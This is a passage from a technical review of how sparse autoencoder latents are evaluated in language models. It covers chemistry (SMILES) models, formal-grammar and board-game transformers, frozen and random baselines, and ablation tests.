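Held-out data doesn't help if the score itself misbehaves. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) scored latents in language models by how much more common a token is when the latent fires:

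enrichment = P(token | latent fires) / P(token)

Suppose a token occurs n times among N tokens, and the latent fires F times, including on all n occurrences. The enrichment is then (n/F) / (n/N) = N/F, so for the same F, a token that occurs 3 times scores as high as one that occurs 3,000 times. The top tokens of the 12 highest-scoring latents occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences would exclude such rare tokens.

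Researchers can measure the inflation by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire search for the best latent. As in the control for ring-state probes, they move whole label sequences between strings of equal length. After 100 shuffles, they can compare the real best score with 100 best scores that arose by chance. Shuffling the labels for only the winning latent would not measure the inflation caused by searching over many latents.

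Neither testing on new molecules nor comparing with shuffled labels rules out a misleading cue. The latent that fires on opening brackets would still correlate with bracket depth on new molecules and would easily beat shuffled labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with matched examples, which differ in the concept but are otherwise alike. It calls a latent a candidate after the first search, validated if it passes on held-out data and matched examples, and causal only if changing it affects the output. To validate a depth latent in SMolLM, a researcher could compare identical tokens at the same position but different bracket depths.

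### One latent or all of them

Balaji and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons in their NovoMolGen models by training one linear probe on all the latents and another on all the neurons to detect the ten most common functional groups. The probe on latents had a higher F1 for seven of the ten groups, but by at most 0.04. In SMI-TED, by contrast, the best single latent beat the best single neuron by 0.27 for chloride.

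The two results are consistent if an SAE mainly rearranges information. A probe can already combine hundreds of neurons into a good chloride detector, so a single latent that detects chloride improves it little, though that latent is much more useful to someone who inspects latents one at a time.

Each latent's strongest correlation with a property, averaged across latents, rises with model size and also changed during training. In the early layers of the 32-million-parameter NovoMolGen model, this average rose from 0.24 to 0.33. In the middle and late layers, it peaked partway through training and then fell slightly. Choosing the strongest of several correlations inflates the average, so its change over training is easier to interpret than its level.

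Cohen and colleagues tested single latents in SMI-TED by setting them to zero and decoding the altered vector. For each of 749 of the 2,501 latents, this turned at least some molecules into different valid ones. Removing the latent they had matched to carbonyls, for example, replaced a carbonyl group with a chain of five carbons. Changing single neurons never produced a different valid molecule, but the comparison isn't fair because they set neurons to their average value and latents to zero, which may be a much larger change for an active latent.

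### Latents for position and for everything except one token

Many of MolFormer's latents don't match any chemical pattern. Kenneth and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each latent's activation and the token's relative position in the string, then averaged it over molecules. They called a latent a position latent if the absolute value of this average was at least 0.6.

Position latents are common in early layers and become rarer later. One at layer 1 fires on upper-case C, more strongly towards the end of the string. Another at layer 6 fires on closing brackets, most strongly on the early ones. A closing-bracket label would score well for that latent but would leave out its dependence on position.

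Kenneth and colleagues also found "anything-but-X" latents, which fire on many different tokens but almost never on a particular set, X. One latent at layer 12 fires on anything but brackets, and one at layer 3 fires on anything but opening brackets and ring digits. They counted a latent as anything-but-X if it was active on at least 20% of tokens on average and inactive on at least 90% of the occurrences of X.

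A search for the highest positive correlation with "token is a bracket" would miss the latent at layer 12, even though it separates brackets from other tokens about as well as a bracket detector does. Kenneth and colleagues don't know what these latents are for and suggest they may be a side effect of a small dictionary.

### Rewriting the same molecule

One molecule has many SMILES strings, so a researcher can change the notation while keeping the chemistry fixed. Here is what happens to the carbonyl carbon of paracetamol, the one with the double-bonded oxygen:

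| Property of the carbonyl carbon | `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` | `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` |
|---|---|---|
| Has a double bond to oxygen | yes | yes |
| Bracket depth | 0 | 1 |
| Ring 1 is open | no | yes |
| Position in the string | 2 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

A latent for carbonyl carbons should respond equally in both strings, while the responses of latents for depth, ring state and position should change. A depth latent should match the depth that a parser computes for the rewritten string. A latent that tracks only position will match depth well on canonical strings, where certain positions tend to have certain depths, but less well on rewritten ones.

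Varadi and colleagues tested how the whole set of active latents changes when a molecule is rewritten as a different string. They measured the overlap between the two sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents active in both strings divided by the number active in at least one.

| Layer | 2,048 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
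| 2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

In the two larger dictionaries, the overlap falls with depth. In the smallest one, it falls until layer 2 and then partly recovers. Varadi and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries have more capacity for latents that depend on position. That fits the results in layers 4 and 5, but in the first three layers the larger dictionaries are more stable.

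They take the high overlap in early layers as a sign that the SAE finds chemical units regardless of order, but latents that only identify the current token would explain it more simply. These latents stay the same when a molecule is rewritten, because rewriting keeps its atoms and mostly changes their order. Two different molecules with similar atoms might also have a high overlap at layer 0. Paracetamol and its meta form would be a good pair for measuring that baseline because they have identical token counts.

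The low overlap in later layers is also ambiguous, because the model reads from left to right. When it reaches the carbonyl carbon, it has already read the oxygen if the string starts with O=C, but not if the string is CC(=O)N, so a perfect carbonyl latent would have to respond differently at that carbon in the two strings. The model was also trained only on canonical strings, so the rewritten ones were unfamiliar.

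MolFormer processes the whole string at once, which removes the first of these problems, but it too was trained only on canonical strings. Kenneth and colleagues compared about 100,000 pairs of canonical and rewritten strings, and about 300,000 pairs of valid strings and corrupted versions with errors in brackets, rings, valence, aromaticity or general syntax. Overall, rewriting a valid string changed the latents more than corrupting it did.

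Replacing one closing bracket in paracetamol with an opening one makes the string invalid but changes only one of its 18 tokens, while the rewritten string in the table above differs from the original at 13 positions. This difference in size makes the effects of the two edits hard to compare, so the results don't show that MolFormer is nearly insensitive to invalid molecules. A fairer test would use corrupted strings with as many displaced tokens as the rewritten ones.

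One latent at layer 12 was consistently more active for both rewritten and corrupted strings. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect whether a string is canonical and valid, but since it also responds to valid rewritten strings, it may simply respond to unfamiliar strings.

They trace much of the effect of rewriting to position latents. For pairs with equal numbers of tokens, they replaced the activations of position latents in the rewritten string with those from the canonical one. They then counted the other latents whose average activation still differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Replacing activations at layers 1, 3 and 6 left one such latent at layer 9 and none at layer 12. Replacing them at layer 1 alone increased the number at layer 3. This is good evidence that early position latents influence later layers, but they don't report a comparison with replacing an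 equal number of other latents. Copying enough activations of any kind from the canonical string might also reduce the differences at later layers.

These comparisons use the highest activation of each latent anywhere in the string. A latent that moved from one atom to another would therefore look unchanged. To sort individual latents, it would be better to keep track of each atom through the rewriting and split the variance of a latent's activation into two parts:

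stability = variance between atoms / (variance between atoms + variance between strings for the same atom)

The first part measures how much the latent's average activation differs from atom to atom. The second measures how much the activation for a given atom changes when only the writing order changes. In an encoder, a latent for carbonyl carbons should have a stability near 1, and a pure position latent should score much lower. A latent for the letter O would also score near 1, so the researcher should first remove latents that the current token explains.

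SMolLM would suit this test better than the model of Varadi and colleagues because it was trained on ten randomly ordered strings per molecule, so rewritten strings resemble its training data. It processes strings from left to right, so the comparison should include only atoms whose neighbors all appear before them in both strings.

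## Testing sparse autoencoders on grammars and games with known structure

When no latent matches a chemical group well, the SAE may have missed the group, or the model may never have represented it. Telling these apart requires a list of what the model ought to track, and nobody has one for chemistry as a whole. We are much closer to having one for formal grammars and board games. Sharma and colleagues chose Dyck strings because they could check both probes and interventions against the right answer. In a board game, a program can replay the moves and give the exact contents of every square.

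### Three small grammars

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on three artificial languages. Each model has two layers, four attention heads and a width of 128, the same width as the larger SMolLM. Each generates valid strings more than 99% of the time.

The three languages are Dyck-2, English and Expr. The English sentences have a simple subject-verb-object structure and draw on six parts of speech, each with ten words. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before the one, two or three expressions it applies to.

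A model can detect when an Expr string is complete by counting the expressions still needed. The count starts at 1. A digit lowers it by one, a one-place operator leaves it unchanged, a two-place operator raises it by one, and a three-place operator raises it by two.

| Token | two-place operator | 4 | three-place operator | 7 | 2 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions still needed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

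Like bracket depth, this count is a linear function of the token counts. It equals 1, plus the number of two-place operators, plus twice the number of three-place operators, minus the number of digits.

Menon and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the hidden states after the first layer, using either an L1 penalty or TopK. They inspected the latents by hand, proposed an explanation for each one and measured how well it correlated with the latent's activation.

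| The latent fires on | Language | SAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens where exactly one more expression is needed | Expr | 256 latents, k = 16 | 0.972 |
| The last token | Expr | 1,024 latents, L1 | 0.984 |
| Adjectives | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.985 |
| Adverbs | English | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.999 |
| Tokens at depth 11 or more | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.924 |
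| Tokens with no open brackets of the first type | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.925 |
| Tokens with no open brackets of the second type | Dyck-2 | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.814 |

They also found a Dyck-2 latent that links matching brackets, mostly at low depths. It takes one of a few values at an opening bracket, and that value determines its value at the matching closing bracket.

The Expr and Dyck-2 latents are more interesting than the adverb latent because they depend on earlier tokens. A word's part of speech follows from the word itself, so the adverb latent's 0.999 is no more surprising than a SMolLM latent that fires on brackets. The last-token latent probably depends on the counter too, because a model that reads from left to right can recognize the last token of an expression only when the count reaches zero.

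To close a Dyck-2 bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the innermost open bracket, but none of the listed latents indicates this when both types are open. The English and Dyck-2 latents come from SAEs with up to 128 latents active at once, as many as the hidden state has dimensions. Reconstruction becomes easy at that point, so these descriptions are hardly sparse.

### Reconstruction depends on the recipe

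Menon and colleagues then replaced the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how many generated strings were valid. They tried four ways of scaling the vectors. Each percentage is an average over all dictionary sizes and sparsity settings.

| Language | Method | No scaling | Input scaled | Input and output directions scaled, with a learned offset | Input and reconstruction scaled |
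|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | L1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dyck-2 | TopK | 49.27% | 50.02% | 3.48% | 0.06% |
| Expr | L1 | 33.31% | 0.06% | 6.50% | 0.49% |
| Expr | TopK | 99.88% | 99.76% | 69.14% | 0.0% |
| English | L1 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 1.13% | 0.01% |
| English | TopK | 92.46% | 80.79% | 50.12% | 0.37% |

On Dyck-2, every L1 recipe fails, and TopK scores from almost 0% to 50%, depending on the scaling. In the same kind of test, Varadi and colleagues kept at least 97% of molecules valid. They used a wider model and trained their SAEs on far more data.

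The TopK SAEs on Dyck-2 probably average 50% because some work well and others fail completely, rather than because they all half work. Menon and colleagues looked for latents only in SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy and still found several for Dyck-2.

The last column is close to zero even for TopK. Scaling the reconstruction to a fixed length discards the original length, which affects how much the next layer's output changes the hidden state. That may be why the model breaks, although scaling only the input does little harm to TopK.

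Menon and colleagues conclude that L1 training consistently fails to find interpretable latents. But their last-token latent came from an L1 SAE, and they trained each SAE for only 5,000 steps. L1 results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, and the table averages over different strengths. The failures are good evidence that L1 is easy to get wrong on a small model, but weaker evidence that it can't work.

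### Clamping a latent

Menon and colleagues tested whether the models use these latents by clamping them. To clamp a latent, they set it to a fixed value at every token, rebuilt the hidden state from the altered latents and let the model continue. The fixed values ranged from the negative of the latent's largest observed activation up to that activation.

In Expr, they clamped the latent that fires when exactly one more expression is needed. If the model relied on this latent, a high value should make it stop after one more expression, even when the string needs several. They gave the model four unfinished strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. At all three clamp values they report (the minimum, zero and the maximum), the model generated exactly the number each string needed.

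Clamping the latent to zero is a meaningful test for all four strings because the latent would normally fire in each one. A digit lowers the count by one, so every expression reaches a count of 1, where the latent fires, just before its last digit. The model still finished the strings correctly with the latent clamped.

In English, only a noun can follow an adjective, so clamping the adjective latent to a high value should produce more nouns. But neither the mix of words nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. Clamping latents for other parts of speech had no effect either.

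### Why a clamp can have no effect

Poor reconstruction isn't the reason for Expr, where the model finished every string correctly with the reconstructed hidden states in place. Unscaled TopK also reconstructs well on English, the only other case for which Menon and colleagues report clamps. Poor reconstruction would be a serious concern for Dyck-2, because if the reconstructed states already break the model, its output may be too garbled for a clamp to make a recognizable difference.

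A more likely explanation is that several latents encode the same variable, like the four depth latents in the earlier example. Clamping the latent for a count of 1 to its maximum while the latent for a count of 4 stays active gives the second layer conflicting signals, and the model may use the count of 4. Similarly, an SAE with 1,024 latents has about 17 for each of the 60 English words. If some fire on individual adjectives, they still identify the word after the general adjective latent is clamped.

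The second layer may also not need the first layer's count. Its attention can draw on every earlier token, and a clamp leaves the identity of those tokens largely intact. Since the count is a linear function of the token counts, attention spread evenly over the string could recompute much of it. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in their two-layer bracket models, where the information needed to close a bracket arrived during the second layer's attention step.

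A researcher could separate these cases by taking two Expr strings that end in the same token but need different numbers of expressions, then copying the last token's entire first-layer hidden state from one to the other. If the model still finished the string correctly, the count did not reach the output through that hidden state, and no choice of SAE could have changed the result. If copying the whole state changed the output but clamping the latent didn't, the SAE failed to isolate what the model uses.

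Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe two ways an SAE can fail. They studied GPT-2 on sentences that name two people, comparing SAE latents with directions computed from labels for the names and their order. The SAE latents were interpretable but gave less control over the model than the labelled directions did. Sometimes an SAE split a yes-or-no property, such as which name came first, into many latents with no clear meaning. In other cases it learned only the stronger of two properties, even when the difference in strength was slight.

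Their editing test doesn't require choosing a single latent in advance. For each pair of inputs, an algorithm searches for a small set of latents to exchange so that the edited hidden state resembles the other input's. The researcher then compares the resulting change in output with the change from copying the whole hidden state. On Expr, this would show whether the count can be edited by exchanging two latents, 20, or only nearly all of them.

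The null results rule out the idea that one latent controls when an expression ends, but the model may still use the count.

### Training latents to affect the output

Menon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a term to the SAE's loss:

Loss = reconstruction error + α · sparsity penalty + β · causal term

Let l₁ and l₂ be the latent activations for two tokens in the same string, and let g(l) be the logits the model produces from latents l. The causal term is the squared difference between

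g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the latents are a 30/70 mix of two tokens' latents, the output should be a 30/70 mix of their outputs. For each token, the method picks the other token in the string with the most similar latents, so the required changes are small.

With this term, the English SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that worked as predicted. Raising an adjective latent produced more nouns, and raising a verb latent produced fewer verbs. Sentences became much less grammatical as soon as the mix of words changed. Menon and colleagues link this drop to the difficulty of separating properties that are correlated in the training data, but much of it comes from the clamp. Clamping an adjective latent makes the model treat every word as an adjective, so it puts nouns after nouns, which this grammar never allows.

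On Dyck-2 and Expr, the new SAEs had no interpretable latents. Menon and colleagues suggest that the causal term rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear, and attention is far from linear. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs allow the same next words wherever they appear, so the model can handle them without using earlier tokens. It needs earlier tokens for nouns, because the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object. Brackets and counts also require earlier tokens.

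A further experiment by Menon and colleagues supports this account. They clamped an adjective latent to its maximum and passed on only part of the resulting change in the second layer. Changing only the feed-forward network's output gave almost the same predictions as the full clamp, with a divergence of 0.0065 (0 means identical). Changing only the attention output barely changed the original predictions, with a divergence of 0.00009 from the unclamped run.

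This makes the method a poor fit for SMILES grammar. It works where the current token is enough to predict what comes next, but in SMILES the prediction also depends on open rings and remaining valence, which depend on earlier tokens.

### Two scores from board games

The grammar studies tested a few hand-picked latents. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to score a whole dictionary. They used two transformers with eight layers and a width of 512, one trained on lists of Othello moves and the other on chess games. The models receive only the moves, but a linear probe can read the contents of the board from their activations almost perfectly.

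Karvonen and colleagues listed yes-or-no properties of the board. Othello has 128, one for each combination of square and disc color, and chess has 768, one for each combination of square and piece type. They turned each latent into a yes-or-no detector that fires when the latent's activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum, and then computed two scores.

Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties. For each property it takes the highest F1 that any latent achieves, then averages over all the properties:

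coverage = (1/G) Σ_g max_i F1(latent i, property g)

where G is the number of properties.

Board reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from all the latents together. On 1,000 games, it finds the latents for each board property by selecting every latent for which the property holds at least 95% of the time when the latent fires. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that a property holds whenever one of that property's latents fires, and scores the predicted board by F1.

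Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ greatly. Suppose ten latents each detect a disc in the same corner without false alarms, but each covers a different tenth of the cases. Each has precision 1 and recall 0.1, so its F1 is only 0.18, and the corner contributes 0.18 to coverage. Together the latents detect every case, so reconstruction of that corner is perfect.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
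|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of the chemical studies lack a random-weight baseline. Here, an SAE trained on a random-weight model recovers almost nothing of the board, so the 0.95 depends on what the Othello model learned. Coverage is weaker evidence of learning, since a random-weight model already reaches about half of the trained model's Othello score.

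Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, all with L1 or a related penalty. Their good results are another reason to doubt that SAEs trained with L1 had to fail on Dyck-2. Their dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on both scores, although the two sizes were nearly the same on standard measures such as reconstruction error.

The same scores would be easy to compute for SMolLM, using properties such as "depth is at least 1", "depth is at least 2" and "ring 1 is open". Scores based on any such list would miss useful latents that the researcher had not thought of, a limitation that Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge for their own list.

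An SAE may not help even when the structure is known. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compared transformers' internal states with a random process whose transition probabilities were known, and found that a fixed SAE did not improve recovery of the transitions.

### Eight kinds of SAE on one model

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, applied these scores to eight kinds of SAE on the same Othello model, including L1, TopK and BatchTopK, each with 8,192 latents. At their default settings, the SAEs varied in sparsity from about 33 active latents per move to 1,808, so Cao and colleagues picked a version of each with close to 219 active latents, though the actual numbers ranged from 184 to 260.

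Even at similar sparsity, board reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Choosing an SAE by sparsity alone could therefore yield one that recovers nearly the whole board or one that misses much of it. The design may not account for all of the difference, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues, three were new, and the two groups used differently scaled hidden states. The chosen sparsity level also isn't very sparse, since 219 active latents is more than three per square on the board.

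Cao and colleagues also found that the software averages coverage over 192 properties, three for each square, but leaves out the 64 for empty squares when it scores the latents. Coverage therefore can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table above has the same flaw, the corrected value is 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above this limit, so Karvonen and colleagues must have scored the probe differently, and the gap in coverage between SAEs and probes may be smaller than it looks.

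The study mainly aimed to detect illegal moves without labels. Cao and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved from one turn to the next and compared it with the usual distance in legal games. This ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Measuring the distance between SAE latent activations instead raised this to about 75% for the best SAE. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 94%.

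### The shapes an SAE can find

The limits of L1 and TopK that Hindupur and colleagues described may explain why SAEs of similar sparsity can differ so much. L1 latents have flat boundaries, as do those of JumpReLU, a variant that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the values of the other latents, which allows more complicated boundaries, but the number of active latents is fixed.

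Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits first on artificial clusters of points. L1 and JumpReLU latents identified a cluster with an F1 of 1 when a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained at least 80% of the variation in a cluster only when k was larger than its number of dimensions.

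The first problem affects counts. If a model stores bracket depth along a straight line, depth 1 lies between depth 0 and depth 2. An L1 latent can fire at depth 1 and above, or at depth 1 and below, but not at depth 1 alone. The two Expr latents from Menon and colleagues fit this pattern. The last-token latent, which came from L1, fires at a count of 0, which is at the end of the line. The latent for a count of exactly 1 came from TopK. Two latents are weak evidence, and the restriction would not apply to a count stored along a curve.

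Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each latent has a reference point among the hidden states, and the latents whose points lie closest to the current hidden state become active. The number of active latents can vary, but their activations always add up to 1.

They then trained two-layer transformers on Menon and colleagues' English grammar and compared four kinds of SAE. The parts of speech formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions, so TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each one well. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. L1 and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and the best sparsity setting varied between parts of speech.

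That result favors SpaDE, but the task suits it unusually well. Each word has exactly one part of speech, so the clusters are separate, and Hindupur and colleagues say they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. In SMILES, a token can be inside a branch and two open rings at once. A design that activates the nearest reference points might give each combination of open rings its own latent, instead of one latent per ring. Othello has similar overlap because many squares are occupied at once, so board scores are probably a better guide to how an SAE would handle ring state.

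### Removing single latents in larger models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested how often a single latent matters to the output of larger models. They studied the simplest case, latents tied to one word, where removing the latent should make the model less likely to predict that word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, removing the latent lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing a comparable latent did.

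The effects were often small. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. A drop of 0.26 multiplies the odds of the word by about 0.77. This shows that the latents contribute to the prediction, but "necessary" is too strong a word for them because it implies that the model fails without them.

How much a latent mattered also varied with the SAE. Cho and colleagues checked whether the word's rank among the model's predictions was no more than twice its earlier rank. It was in 96% to 98% of cases with the LlamaScope SAEs, but in only 62% to 71% with the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. They attribute this difference to how the SAEs were trained, but they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the language models could be responsible. Better evidence comes from two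 sets of SAEs on the same Gemma models, where removing latents for the same words affected later layers to different degrees.

A latent can also matter without having a consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how all the logits changed. Few latents pushed the output in the same direction each time. Latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had especially varied effects, because the correct word changed with the prompt.

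Grammar latents might well behave the same way. A latent for "ring 1 is open" could raise the probability of the digit 1 after one atom and lower the probability of ending the string after another. Averaging its effect on one token over all positions could make the latent look useless. Menon and colleagues measured such an average, the overall mix of words, in their clamping experiments on English.

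Hoang and colleagues also explain which baseline to use. They compare the model's output on the full SAE reconstruction with its output on the reconstruction minus one latent:

effect = logits(reconstruction without latent j) − logits(full reconstruction)

Comparing the altered reconstruction with the original hidden state would mix the latent's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error.

Another problem is that researchers usually pick the latents that correlate best with a label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that correlation can't in general predict what an intervention will do. Ordinary inputs show how the model responds to hidden states that occur naturally, but changing one latent can create a hidden state that no ordinary input produces.

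In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this changed the hidden states only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

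Their alternative is to use the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each entry of the hidden state. For an intervention that changes the hidden state by Δ, the predicted effect is

effect ≈ average of Δ · gradient

taken over many inputs. For individual ablations with any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction of change in 91% to 97% of cases. A prediction based on the relationship between activations and outputs was right in 17% to 35%. Part of that low score may come from looking only at the last token, since the method predicts no change for a latent that fires only earlier.

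On a small model, a researcher can skip the prediction and remove every latent in turn. SMolLM's eight SAEs have 4,096 latents in total, and measuring each one's effect on a few thousand held-out strings would take little compute. The researcher should record the effects separately for closing brackets, ring digits and bond symbols, and remove related latents in groups as well as one by one. Menon and colleagues clamped latents they had chosen for their meaning, so a full sweep of the Expr dictionary might still find some that affect when the expression ends.

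## Random baselines, unstable dictionaries and merged features in sparse autoencoders

Removing each latent in turn shows which ones affect the output, but not whether training the SAE made them meaningful. A dictionary of random directions might pass many of the same tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this possibility first on artificial data and then on language models.

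### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states of width 100 from 3,200 known features, each with its own random direction. About 20 features were active at a time. They matched the SAEs to the data by giving them 3,200 latents with about 20 active, then compared each feature with the closest latent.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (in a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must also reconstruct the hidden state on their own) also recovered almost none. All three still explained about 67% of the variance.

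In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

Explained variance can be high despite this failure because common features dominate it. In the second version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct well while missing nearly all the others. In the first version, the three failing SAEs must have found other directions that combine into good reconstructions. Many such combinations are possible with 20 active latents in 100 dimensions.

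SMolLM's hidden states have similar widths (64 and 128), but probably far fewer than 3,200 features. Some of its grammatical properties are also very common; in paracetamol, for example, ring 1 is open at half the tokens. The result is therefore more worrying for rare properties, such as having four rings open at once, than for ordinary ring state.

### Three SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting either the encoder or the decoder:

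1. The Frozen Decoder has random output directions that never change. Only the encoder and the offsets learn.
2. The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random output directions, but they can move a little. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8 is moved back to that limit.
3. The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights. Training adjusts only the threshold at which each latent fires and the output directions.

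They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds (random starting points).

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
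| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns show how accurately a concept, such as a text's language, can be predicted from a few latents, with chance at 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict where the latent fires. The frozen SAEs scored up to 0.87 on this test, and the trained ones scored 0.90.

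Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their own results give reason to question this. The headline comparisons use the best baseline for each test: the Frozen Decoder for probing (0.69, against 0.72 for trained SAEs) and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every metric. Across all their models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the best latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

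The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. At the limit, an output direction has the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

where d₀ is the random starting direction and u is any perpendicular direction of length 1. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. Still, when they tightened the limit to 0.95, best-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so partial alignment can't explain most of the result.

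So training an SAE adds something, but much less than a score of 0.90 or 0.72 alone suggests. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

### Freezing an SAE on a SMILES model

The same comparison would be cheap on SMolLM:

1. Save the hidden states after each pass and assign whole molecules to training, selection or test.
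2. Train an ordinary SAE and the three baselines on the same hidden states, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. Repeat with at least three seeds.
3. For each label, such as bracket depth or ring state, choose the best latent in each SAE on the selection molecules and score it on the test molecules.
4. Run the model on each SAE's reconstructions and count the valid strings.
5. Report the gap between the ordinary SAE and each baseline separately for every label.

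With eight passes and three seeds, this takes 96 small SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues advise drawing the Frozen Decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real hidden states. For the other two baselines, they advise drawing the weights uniformly from all directions.

The limit of 0.8 is too loose for a narrow model, because random directions lie closer together in fewer dimensions. In SMolLM's 64-wide hidden state, the nearest of 512 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with any chosen feature. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity is about 0.09, even with 73,728 latents. Moving SMolLM's nearest direction as far as the 0.8 limit allows could raise its similarity to the feature to about 0.85, which is close to finding the feature. With a limit of 0.95, the similarity could reach about 0.64.

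We can't predict from Gemma how well the baselines would do on SMolLM. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of the frozen SAEs' probing scores to lucky matches among tens of thousands of latents, and such matches are less likely with 512. But random directions are closer together in a narrow model, which would tend to raise the baselines' scores.

Labels that depend only on the current token are likely to give the smallest gaps. If the hidden state mostly reflects the current token, any random encoder direction becomes a perfect detector for one token type when the threshold is high enough that only that type exceeds it. SMolLM has only 50 token types, so 512 random latents would probably include detectors for many of them.

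### SAEs on untrained transformers

The frozen baselines keep the trained model but randomize part of the SAE. The untrained baseline instead uses an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

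A language model explained each latent from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in new text. In the largest Pythia model, SAEs from the trained and randomized networks got similar scores. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. This suggests that a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce many latents with good explanations.

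Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the tokens on which the latents fired. They measured the variety of these tokens by entropy:

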